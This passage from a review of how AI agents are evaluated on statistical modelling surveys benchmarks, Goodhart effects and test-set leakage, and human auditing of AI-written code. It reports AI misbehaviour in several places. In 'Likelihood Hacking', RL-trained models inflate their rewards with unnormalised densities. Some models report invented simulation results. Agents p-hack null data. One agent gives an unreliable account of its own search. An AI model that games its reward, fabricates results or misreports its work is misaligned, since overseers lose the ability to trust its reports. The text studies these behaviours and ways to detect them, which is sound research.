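| A new rate each week | 4 | 1.1 | 7.5% |

All three programs run and give the same average. If the machine has good and bad weeks, only the third estimates the risk correctly, but a grader who checks the average or whether the code runs can't tell them apart.

The opposite problem is that several answers can be defensible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 human teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, so a grader with a single answer key would have to fail one of the two groups.

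### Matching a known finding

Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *DiscoveryBench*, collected 264 tasks from more than 20 published papers and added 903 artificial ones. To build the real tasks they first had to reproduce published results, which took up to 90 person-hours per dataset and often failed. They describe each finding by its context (where or for whom it holds), its variables and the relationship between them. The agent receives the data and a question that leaves out one of these parts, and GPT-4 compares its answer with the known finding:

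$$\text{score}=F_1(\text{contexts})\times\frac1{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}F_1(\text{variables}_i)\times r_i$$

$M$ is the set of the agent's claims whose context matches. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of what the agent named that is right) and recall (the share of the right answer that it named). The relationship score $r_i$ is 1 for an exact match, ½ for a vaguer statement that includes the right one, and 0 otherwise.

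For example, suppose the known finding is that on night shifts, faults rise in proportion to load and temperature. An agent answers that on night shifts, faults rise with load. It leaves out temperature, one of the three variables, so $F_1=0.8$. Its relationship is too vague and gets only ½, so the total score is $0.8\times\tfrac12=40\%$. If the agent adds a claim about day shifts, the context score drops from 1 to ⅔ and the total to 27%, even if the extra claim is true.

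Majumder and colleagues chose not to score the agent's method, because several routes can lead to the same finding. This means that a guess can earn marks. Llama 3 scored 11.5% when it saw only the question and a description of the dataset. With access to the data, it scored between 11.5% and 13.5% in three of the four agent designs.

The best result on DiscoveryBench in 2024 was about 25%, from an agent that could see its score and retry up to three times. Without that help, the best was 16%. These scores are out of date, since they come from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3. *AstaBench* (2025), a later suite of scientific tasks, includes DiscoveryBench. A newer agent may well score higher on it, but the score still wouldn't measure the quality of the statistical model behind an answer.

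### Matching experts' decisions

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) grades the steps of an analysis. Eleven trained analysts worked independently on research questions with 12 datasets and recorded their decisions. GPT-4 suggested more options, and the analysts judged its suggestions and each other's decisions. They agreed on 75–80% of the human decisions but only 13–27% of GPT-4's. The final answer key has 536 decisions.

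An agent must submit a list of variables, code that prepares the data, and a statistical model. Software turns the code into a graph of how each column depends on the others, so two scripts that calculate the same column in different ways count as making the same decision. GPT-4o compares the statistical models using written descriptions of them. The score combines precision with coverage, which is the share of the experts' decisions that the agent finds over ten runs.

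The highest score in 2024 was 44.8%, for an agent based on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's analysis code ran 96% of the time, but every language model tested had precision below 35% and coverage below 13% on statistical models. Code that ran was therefore not good evidence of a well-chosen statistical model. These figures are from an earlier generation of language models.

BLADE reveals more about modelling than DiscoveryBench does, because an agent can't get full marks for a lucky answer. But BLADE compares only the type of model and its variables with the experts' choices. It doesn't test whether the model fits the data, and it counts a sound choice as a miss if none of the experts considered it. On the fault record, an agent that chose a negative binomial would match an expert who did the same, even if both overlooked the bad weeks. Gu and colleagues also leave out the interpretation of results, because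 it can depend on an analyst's subjective reading of the problem.

### Running the code

In *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), agents write programs for scientific tasks that subject experts validated. Scripts assess the programs, and student annotators also graded programs using rubrics.

Xu and colleagues' unit tests caught none of the planted faults, but comparing scores on held-out data with those of a correct program caught more than half. A benchmark that runs code can therefore measure the quality of a statistical model to some extent, provided its scripts test predictions on new data and a good program is available for comparison.

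### Thousands of analyses of the same data

Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with agents based on four language models. They used the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and US election surveys. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so that any disagreement would come from the method.

The survey question was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. Estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed an audit. The agents differed in how many control variables they used, which type of regression they ran, how they calculated standard errors and how they pooled election years. Some of the spread can occur even with the same instructions and language model. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six language models on one task and found that results varied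 between runs with identical settings.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run and passed 67% of the runs. It rejected 18% of the runs by agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48% of the runs by agents based on Qwen3 Coder, so it may have favoured its own way of working. Many of the rejected runs came from agents instructed to look for support for the hypothesis. Runs by agents with neutral instructions passed 77% of the time.

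*ForkSCOPE* (2026) gives the study's pass rate as 86%, perhaps from another version. It also reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from the analyses did not fit the study's fixed list of decisions, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. A grader who uses such a list can therefore miss a decision that affects the result.

More detailed instructions can help. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate.

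### The choices behind the spread

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how much individual choices matter. They gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large US stock fund and asked for the yearly trend in six features of the market. The table shows four of the six features. The spread is the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates, in percentage points per year.

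| Feature | Spread | Most influential choice | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed correlations | 17% |

Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Both can be true, because the dollar value of trading can rise with the share price even as fewer shares are traded. Predictive checks cannot settle this disagreement, because the agents are measuring different things. But held-out data could help decide whether to model logarithms or raw values, since that choice changes what the model assumes about trends and noise.

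For four of the six features, the spread between agents was more than three times the standard error a typical agent reported. A reader of a single report would therefore see only a small part of the uncertainty.

### When agents agree

Agents can agree because they share habits. All the agents based on Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with variance ratios, while 87% of those based on Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelations. When Gao and Xiao repeated the study with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares and the spread for volume fell from 10.7 to 1.7, but this doesn't make shares the better measure. None of the 150 Claude agents used a method that 58% of human teams had chosen for a similar task, although the wording of the instructions may have steered them away from it.

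Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' results, though 42% of the agents switched to another measure afterwards. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. They seem to have copied what they read without resolving which measure to use.

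Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the possible choices for analysing a study, a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone sees an estimate, and a third runs combinations of the rest. They applied it to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. Depending on the study, 0% to 78% of the analyses found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the published result.

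Unlike a single grade, these shares show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. They don't show which model is best. Like the flat average in Domke's work, they give every accepted analysis the same weight, however well it fits. They also leave out any choice that no agent listed.

### Updating beliefs without inference software

Most of the systems in earlier sections leave Bayesian inference to software such as PyMC. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models can do it themselves. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and the formulas that determine the results of each experiment. The agent chooses an experiment and sees the result. It then states a probability for every class. For each class $\theta$, Filbry and colleagues compare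 the correct probability from Bayes' rule, $p(\theta)$, with the agent's stated probability, $q(\theta)$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

The divergence measure penalises answers that are too certain as well as those that are too vague. If the correct probabilities for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that answers 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37, and so does one that answers 0.999 and 0.001.

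Language models that had to answer without reasoning first ended up giving the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, three newer open models had close to zero divergence from the Bayesian agent, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

In a harder version of the test, the likelihood has no exact formula because each protein has hidden attributes that the calculation must average over. Without a way to run code, language models correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported invented results as if they had run one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could use Python, it wrote a working simulation and its divergence fell almost to zero. This supports leaving the calculation to software.

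Language models can also give inconsistent probabilities when they can't see their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues asked models for related probabilities in separate conversations and checked the answers against basic rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other might add up to more than 1, which breaks a rule. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked within one conversation, Gemini's answers broke a rule in 10% of scenarios, and the answers of Gemma 4, an open model, did so in one scenario out of 30. A loop that starts a new conversation each round should therefore pass on its current probabilities as numbers.

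None of this tests how well an agent chooses a model. In the protein worlds, the formulas in the prompt are correct and the list always includes the true class.

### Two research questions, graded by the people who had answered them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had people grade whole projects. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of language-model credit for each. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for a conference.

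Both reviewers rejected the papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but they were weak at deciding what the evidence could support. One agent studied how to detect when new data differ from the data that a network such as TabPFN usually receives. It tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Similarly, a set of insignificant results from CriticAL doesn't rule out a significant result from a test it didn't try.

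The agent's own AI reviewer had also raised this objection, but in a list with many minor points, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded to fundamental criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In terms of Box's loop, the reviewer found the flaw at the criticism step, but the agents did not fix the design when they revised.

The AI reviewers had no good paper to judge, so they might reject everything. The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are too few to estimate a general success rate, although a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The overall scores also combine the quality of the analysis with originality and writing, so they can't show why the papers were rejected. The written reviews show that poor experimental design and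 unsupported conclusions were among the main reasons.

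## What happens when a system revises until its checks pass

The people who reviewed the agents' papers each judged a finished project once. In Box's loop, the checks run after every revision, and the system changes its program in response. The more often it does so, the weaker the evidence a passed check provides. Researchers call this a Goodhart effect, in which a measure loses its value as evidence once a system is selected or optimised to do well on it. The effect has several causes in Box's loop, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

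### Fitting and checking with the same data

A posterior predictive check uses the real data twice, once to fit the program and once to judge it. The fitting pulls the simulations towards the data, so the two look more alike than they should. *Posterior Predictive p-Values* (Meng, 1994) showed that the p-values of a correct program therefore tend to cluster around one half instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1.

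In the extreme case, the test statistic is the quantity the program fits. If the engineer checks the steady-rate program by comparing average faults per day, the simulated averages centre on the real one, and the p-value is close to one half for any record.

Most statistics overlap only partly with what the program fits. Let $r$ be the correlation, over repeated datasets from a correct program, between the statistic and the fitted parameter. In large samples, the standardised difference between real and simulated values should have a standard deviation of 1, but in a posterior predictive check it has

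$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}}$$

because fitting removes part of the real data's deviation and uncertainty about the parameter adds the same amount to the simulations.

Suppose a second machine averages one fault a day, and the statistic is the number of fault-free days. Under a Poisson program, about 18 days in fifty would be fault-free, and $r^2$ is about 0.58, so the formula gives 0.51. A two-sided check at the 5% level then rejects about one in 7,000 correct programs instead of one in 20. It also needs about 27 fault-free days to reject the program, whereas a calibrated check would need about 23. A machine whose counts have twice the Poisson variance could easily have 25, and the Poisson program would pass.

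The variance-to-mean ratio worked on the original fault record because its distribution under a Poisson program barely depends on the rate. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes the same exception for "pivotal" measures, whose distribution doesn't depend on the unknown quantities. But such statistics tend to become less useful as the loop revises the program. When the loop adds a parameter to repair a failed check, the new program fits what the check measures, and $r$ rises towards 1. The Bonferroni correction in *CriticAL* makes a check that already misses faults miss more.

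### Holding data back for the check

Statisticians have known how to correct these p-values since 2000. Bayarri and Berger's *P Values for Composite Null Models* proposed removing the statistic's own information from the posterior before simulating, and Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura's *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* studied how such p-values behave in large samples. According to Li and Huggins's *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022), the corrections need either a new derivation for each model or a lot of computing. These requirements make them hard to use in a loop that writes a new program every round.

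Li and Huggins split the data instead. The software fits the program to one part, simulates the other, and compares the statistic on the simulated and real versions of it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) points out that the posterior from the first part then acts as a prior for the second. The check therefore has the form Box proposed.

In one test, Li and Huggins fitted a Poisson model to counts whose variance was about 200 times their mean. When the statistic was the mean, the ordinary check almost never detected the misfit, even with 5,000 observations. The split check detected it about 90% of the time. When the statistic was the average of the squared counts, both checks detected it reliably, so a good statistic can matter more than a calibrated p-value.

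The 90% doesn't improve with more data, and the split check has almost no power when the statistic is the mean and counts vary less than a Poisson model predicts. For those cases, Li and Huggins divide the data into many groups, run a split check on each, and test whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread. This method needs a large dataset. Their suggested number of groups would split the fifty-day record into six groups of about eight days, with about four days in each for fitting and four for checking.

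If the machine has good and bad weeks, the engineer should hold out whole weeks of data, because holding out scattered days would break up the spells that the check depends on. Once the system has rewritten its program because of a failed split check, the held-out data have helped to shape the program, so another check on the same data is no longer independent.

### The luck of the best candidate

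When a loop scores many programs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually too high, even if every score is an unbiased estimate. Suppose 20 programs are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 errors averages 1.87 standard deviations, so the chosen program appears, on average, about 0.037 better than it is. With 1,000 programs, the average overestimate rises to 0.065.

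Programs scored on the same test data share part of their error, because an unusual test point affects them all. Only the part they don't share helps one program beat another. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winner's advantage from luck falls by a factor of about three, to 0.012. Many of the changes AutoStan kept produced gains smaller than that.

A final test set that nobody uses until the loop has finished removes this bias, because the winner was not chosen using those data. The winner's score on that set can still be imprecise. If the log density has a standard deviation of 1 across observations, an average over 200 of them has a standard error of 0.07, which is larger than the bias removed. The difference between the winner's score and a simple program's score on the same observations is usually more precise.

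A final test may show that the chosen candidate is mediocre, but it can't fix the choice. If the developer then goes back and picks another candidate, the test has become part of the selection process. A test set from the same fifty days as the training data also provides little evidence about how the model will perform next year.

### How a test set leaks through its scores

Chance gains in the test score add up much faster when each new program starts from the best one so far. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no real effect, and each moves the score up or down at random with a standard deviation of 0.002. The best single change would appear to gain about 0.005. If the agent instead keeps every change that seems to help, and their effects add up, the apparent gain is about 0.08, sixteen times as much. The agent never sees the test data, but each decision to keep or revert a change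 carries a little information about that data into the program.

The run in which Dürr's agent beat the true process followed this pattern on a small scale, with four successive gains of 0.0001 to 0.0010.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, designed a way to answer many questions from the same held-out data. The data sit behind software that works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a program, and the software computes its average score on both the training data and the held-out data.
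2. If the two averages agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the software returns the training average. The analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data except that they agree.
3. If the averages disagree, the software returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

The noise stops the analyst from learning the quirks of individual test points. Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate if the held-out set is large enough. The required size grows only logarithmically with the number of questions, but roughly with the square root of the budget for disagreements. An agent can therefore ask many questions if it rarely overfits, but constant overfitting soon exhausts the budget.

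In a loop like AutoStan, noise strong enough to protect 200 test points would hide most of the gains that the agent acted on. The method's proof also assumes that each observation's score lies within a fixed range, whereas a log score has no lower limit. The software would have to cap the score, which would then no longer fully penalise confident but wrong predictions. A simpler precaution is to tell the agent only whether a change beat the previous best by more than the margin of error. The agent then learns less about the test data from each answer, but it still learns something.

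### Densities that don't add up to one

All of this assumes that the score measures what it should. The log score rewards honest forecasts only if the reported densities are *normalised*, meaning that they add up, or integrate, to 1 over all the values the data could take. If the true distribution is $p$ and a program reports densities $q$ with a total of $M$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(y)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(y)]+\log M$$

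If a program's total probability mass $M$ is 1, its average log score can't exceed that of the true distribution. Doubling every density raises $M$ to 2 and adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to the log score per observation without improving the predictions.

Dürr argues that an agent can't game the log score with over- or under-confident predictions, which is true if the predictive densities are normalised. But AutoStan takes the log densities from the agent's own program, and Dürr describes no test that they are normalised. Adding $\log 2$ to each log density would have moved the final score in the main example from 1.226 to 0.533, where lower is better and the true process scores 1.144. On real data, the true process's score isn't available for comparison, so a gain of 0.69 could be mistaken for a real improvement.

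Researchers have seen language models do this in training. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, used reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a language model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward was the log marginal likelihood of a PyMC program. They say that a program "likelihood hacks" if the marginal likelihoods it reports for all possible datasets don't add up to 1:

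$$\sum_y Z(y)\neq1$$

Here $Z(y)$ is the reported marginal likelihood of dataset $y$, and an integral replaces the sum for continuous data.

Karwowski and colleagues used datasets of three coin flips in their main experiment. Only eight such datasets are possible, so software can add up the values a program assigns to all of them. A small language model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote 800 programs per training step for just under 30 steps, and the training was run twice. A normalised program can't give a dataset a probability above 1, so its log reward can't exceed 0. But 64 programs in one run and 42 in the other had log rewards above 0, out of about 17,000 working programs in each run. Some reached the cap of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of nearly 500 million.

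Most of the high-scoring programs used a PyMC command that adds an arbitrary number to the log probability. The command has legitimate uses, and some of the programs labelled it "regularisation", which is one of them. One program added about 9.2, which multiplies the probability of every dataset by 10,000. In a separate regression experiment, a Stan program added the sum of its squared errors to its score, so its score rose as its predictions got worse.

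A program's reward can be invalid even when it isn't above 0. Another program used the observed flips to set the chance of heads, then used that chance to predict the same flips. A program that did this perfectly would give each of the eight possible datasets a probability of 1. Each value is possible on its own, but together they add up to 8, when they should add up to 1.

The experiment shows that such programs appear and that the reward favours them. It gives weaker evidence of how much the training increased their frequency. Karwowski and colleagues compare the 4.6% and 3.6% of programs that used the suspicious command with an exploit rate below 1% in seven untrained language models. But those seven did not include the model they trained, and not every use of the command is an exploit. The instructions also listed the command as allowed, and one of the published exploits dates from step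 0. Loops that only prompt a language model, like AutoStan, put less pressure on it than training does, but they can still keep a hacked program if one appears.

A density can also fail to integrate to one by accident. Domke's weights were wrong, probably because Stan's notation dropped the constants from the priors, and no agent was trying to raise a score. In their Stan experiment, Karwowski and colleagues turned off the default setting that omits these constants.

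### Checking that the densities are valid

Karwowski and colleagues prevent likelihood hacking by restricting the language in which programs are written. Their safe language has three rules:

- A program must score each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else until it has done so.
- It can't add arbitrary numbers to the log probability.
- It can't add two densities together, although it can take a weighted average of them.

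Under these rules, each data point contributes one normalised density, given the points before it, so the product of these densities integrates to 1. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no program in the language can likelihood hack. They also built checkers that apply similar rules to PyMC and Stan.

The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one honest program. The test was easy because most of the exploits used the same command, and one honest program is too few to estimate how often the checker rejects good ones. Training runs gave better evidence. In six runs without a checker or a language-model judge, 11 of 961 sampled programs were not normalised, compared with none of 638 in three runs with one. But three runs are few, and two of them lasted only 12 steps.

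Restricting the language also excludes useful programs. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62% could pass SafeStan, the Stan checker, with at most minor changes. The main obstacles were improper priors, which give no valid marginal likelihood anyway, and mixtures, which Stan users normally write with a command SafeStan forbids. The outlier mixture that gave AutoStan its best score would probably fail for that reason. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that proper priors and a built-in mixture command would raise the share to 79.5%.

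A loop can also test the densities directly, without restricting the language. To check a forecast of one day's faults, the evaluator can replace the real count with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and add up the probabilities the program reports. The total should be 1. If the program reads the answer, it gives every substituted count a high probability, and the total exceeds 1. This check takes little computation for one count at a time but is impractical for many continuous outcomes at once. A program that passes may still be misspecified or overfitted, since normalisation only makes its score comparable with other scores.

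Researchers face the same problem of what to count when they score AI systems. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how it scores attempts that cheat. More test tasks would make such an estimate more precise, but they wouldn't settle whether to count a cheating attempt as a success.

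### Agents that search for a result

When an agent chooses the analysis as well as the program, it can select and adapt at every step. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. An analyst who picked the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

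Agents can also lean towards a result when the request doesn't invite them to search for one. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told agents to analyse data rigorously and gave each a short statement of belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, then reported one of the hundred. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects of immigration on support for welfare. The gap was 72% as large as the one between human teams with opposing views. It shrank but didn't disappear when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

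In the record of all hundred models, the two groups of agents had nearly identical results in the first round. The gap between them widened as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when they picked one model to report. So both the leak through repeated scoring and the choice of a favourite contributed to the gap.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a weaker effect in two agents explicitly instructed to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. The share of significant estimates in the hypothesised direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. The instruction had more effect on the agents' verdicts about whether the hypothesis was supported. For instance, the second agent counted it as supported if either of two estimates was significant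 in five of 20 runs, up from one. Miao's agents had to fit a hundred models and report one, which may explain why their estimates moved more.

### Fixing the analysis in advance, or correcting it afterwards

Researchers usually guard against this kind of search by preregistering, which means committing to an analysis before they see the data. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that specifying the full analysis in an agent's prompt would work, but say it would remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) adds that when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, a researcher can also try different models and settings until one gives the desired result. Rerunning the chosen model and settings may give the same answer, so a successful replication would not reveal the search.

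Choosing the test statistics in advance stops the critic from trying statistics until one shows a discrepancy, but it doesn't stop the system from revising a program until it passes the chosen checks. A fixed list also can't include a check for a fault that nobody thought of.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead let the agent search and correct its p-value afterwards. An agent is software, so they can reset it and run it again on random subsamples of the data. They divide the subsamples by whether the originally chosen analysis gives a p-value there at least as small as the reported one, $u$. If the agent chooses the same analysis again in a share $a_1$ of those favourable subsamples and a share $a_0$ of the others, the corrected p-value is

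$$\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}$$

The correction applies Bayes' rule to the agent's choice of analysis. If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value doesn't change. If $u=0.03$, $a_1=0.8$ and $a_0=0.2$, the p-value rises to 0.11. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to near 5%.

It also shows that an agent's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. In one application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Having agents adjust their own p-values for multiple tests didn't solve the problem, because they decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

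The correction requires many agent runs, and the agent must choose the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely when the request is as open as "find me something interesting". The agent must also select analyses in much the same way on a small subsample as on the full data, and more runs can't fix a mismatch between the two. The correction doesn't account for a person who reads the first result and rewrites the prompt.

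### A separate evaluator

Another remedy is to have someone other than the analyst judge the work. Miao and colleagues sent all 160 final analyses to an AI reviewer, which found no major methodological error in 86% of them. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields looked at 40, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31. They may well have been right about each analysis, but the fault lay in how it was chosen from 100 candidates, and the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis without the other 99.

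Miao and colleagues therefore propose an "m-value", the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and record many analyses. When they applied this to results that human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5% fell within the most extreme 5% of the agents' results. The estimate depends on which analyses the agents run, and agents built on the same language model often make similar choices.

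An evaluator can also read the whole session. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions it recommended removing days with unfavourable results, and some users had asked it to look for any seven-day period with a significant effect. The team that runs the system now audits completed sessions for such requests and for exclusions made after the results were known. Such an audit can find a search that the final report omits, if the log recorded it. The auditor still has to decide which days or models the analyst had a good reason to drop.

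## Whether people can audit the models that AI systems build

An auditor can see from a complete log what an AI system tried, but someone still has to judge the final model. Many of the systems in earlier sections write readable programs, and their developers often present this as a safeguard. Dürr, for instance, expects people to catch AutoStan's artefacts by reading the Stan code. How well reading the code works depends on what the reader has to find.

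### What an auditor has to do

An auditor has to read a model's assumptions, trace each one to evidence or to someone's judgement, predict how the model will behave, and notice what is missing. The revised fault program, with priors added, is short enough to try all of this:

```
m ~ Exponential(mean = 10)
r ~ Exponential(mean = 2)
for each day d:
    rate[d] ~ Gamma(mean = m, shape = r)
    faults[d] ~ Poisson(rate[d])
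```

The model's code takes a minute to read. Each day has its own fault rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution. Finding out why each assumption was made takes longer, because the code doesn't give the reasons. The engineer added the gamma distribution after a failed variance check, but the two prior means are guesses.

Predicting the program's behaviour requires a calculation. With $m=4$ and $r=2$, the number of faults in a week has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of about 9.2. An auditor who assumes a normal distribution would put the chance of more than 60 faults at 0.02%, when the program implies about 0.2%. Simulating the program a few hundred thousand times would correct the error.

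None of this reveals the missing weekly pattern. The program assumes that the days are independent, but only the position of the `rate` line shows it. Moving that line into a loop over weeks would raise the computed chance of a breach from 0.2% to 7.5%. An auditor who has never thought about bad weeks has no reason to question the line's position. If the program ignores the machine's age or its repairs, the code has no line about them for an auditor to question.

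### Seeing the coefficients and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Laypeople predicted apartment prices with help from a linear regression that used either two features or eight. Some saw its coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was presented.

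In the first experiment, 1,250 participants judged twelve apartments after practicing on ten others. The last two of the twelve had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the regression priced them much too high. Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature version were best at guessing the regression's predictions. But participants who saw coefficients were less likely to correct the two inflated prices than those who saw a black box.

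Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and two later experiments support that explanation. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the regression, those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those who saw coefficients in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the gap between the groups almost disappeared. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the regression's predictions and at estimating the prices.

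A statistician could probably handle a model with eight coefficients. Still, the experiments suggest that an auditor should write down what a good model ought to predict before reading the code. The note about unusual apartments is harder to reproduce in an audit, because someone first has to know which cases are unusual.

### Finding bugs in AI-written code

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which students received AI-generated code with deliberately inserted bugs. It covered 917 students and 2,636 sessions. Of all the sessions, 89.57% ended in success, but that isn't the share of inserted bugs that students noticed. Most of the bugs were small local changes, such as a different operator or number, which a student can often find by running the code on an example. The fault program would pass such tests. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes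 that some semantically complex problems still need a person to fix them.

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), analysts from a large software company checked analyses written by AI. The study separates checks that start from the procedure from checks that start from the data, and noticing a possible problem from confirming one. The starting point could matter a lot for the fault record. A plot of the daily counts might show bad days in clumps, and the auditor could then confirm from the code that the program ignores this clumping. Reading the code first would not reveal the clumps. The researchers tried to make participants alert to errors, so people in ordinary work may be less careful.

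### How Kernel Autoresearch invents kernels

The Automatic Statistician and AutoGP build kernels from grammars, which guarantee that every candidate is valid but exclude any kernel the grammar can't express. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) instead lets coding agents write new kernels as Python programs.

A free-form program may not be a valid kernel. Suwandi and colleagues asked language models for 40 unrestricted programs and tested them on random inputs. A hidden set of harder tests then exposed 12 of the 35 that passed as invalid. In a second batch, it exposed 18 out of 31. Most of those 18 broke the rule that the covariance between two points can't depend on which other points are present. Requiring a proof before the code reduced the failures to 8 out of 37, but most of the remaining failures were coding errors in programs with correct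 proofs, which an auditor who read only the proof would have missed.

Kernel Autoresearch therefore has the agent write only a component, and a trusted interpreter builds the kernel from it. In the simplest case, the component is a function $\varphi$ that turns an input into a list of numbers, and the interpreter sets $k(x,x')=\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')$. Any such kernel meets the validity condition, because

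$$\sum_i\sum_j c_ic_j\,\varphi(x_i)^\top\varphi(x_j)=\Big\|\sum_i c_i\,\varphi(x_i)\Big\|^2\ge 0$$

The agent can also supply wave frequencies, a transformation of the inputs to a standard kernel, or a combination of valid kernels. Each session then has five steps:

1. *Register.* The agent fills in 14 fields, including the kernel's formula, the closest known kernel, the behaviour it expects and a test that could prove it wrong.
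2. *Write.* It submits the component's code and a range for each adjustable parameter.
3. *Check.* Software tests the component on sample inputs, for instance by shuffling, removing and duplicating points.
4. *Tune.* Software tries up to 64 parameter settings and keeps the best.
5. *Freeze.* Software fixes the program, scores it and stores it in an archive that later sessions can draw on.

After about a dozen sessions, separate validation data determine which program to use. The kernel is mathematically guaranteed to be valid as long as the component always gives the same finite output for the same input. The guarantee doesn't cover the registered description, which the agent writes before tuning.

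### Forecasts of greenhouse gases

In the forecasting experiment, the agent developed kernels on monthly records of carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. Suwandi and colleagues tested the chosen kernel on three other gases. Concentrations of two, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose and then fell, unlike those in any of the training records. Each test hid 48 months of data, and some tests reversed time, so the kernel was used to reconstruct earlier readings from later ones.

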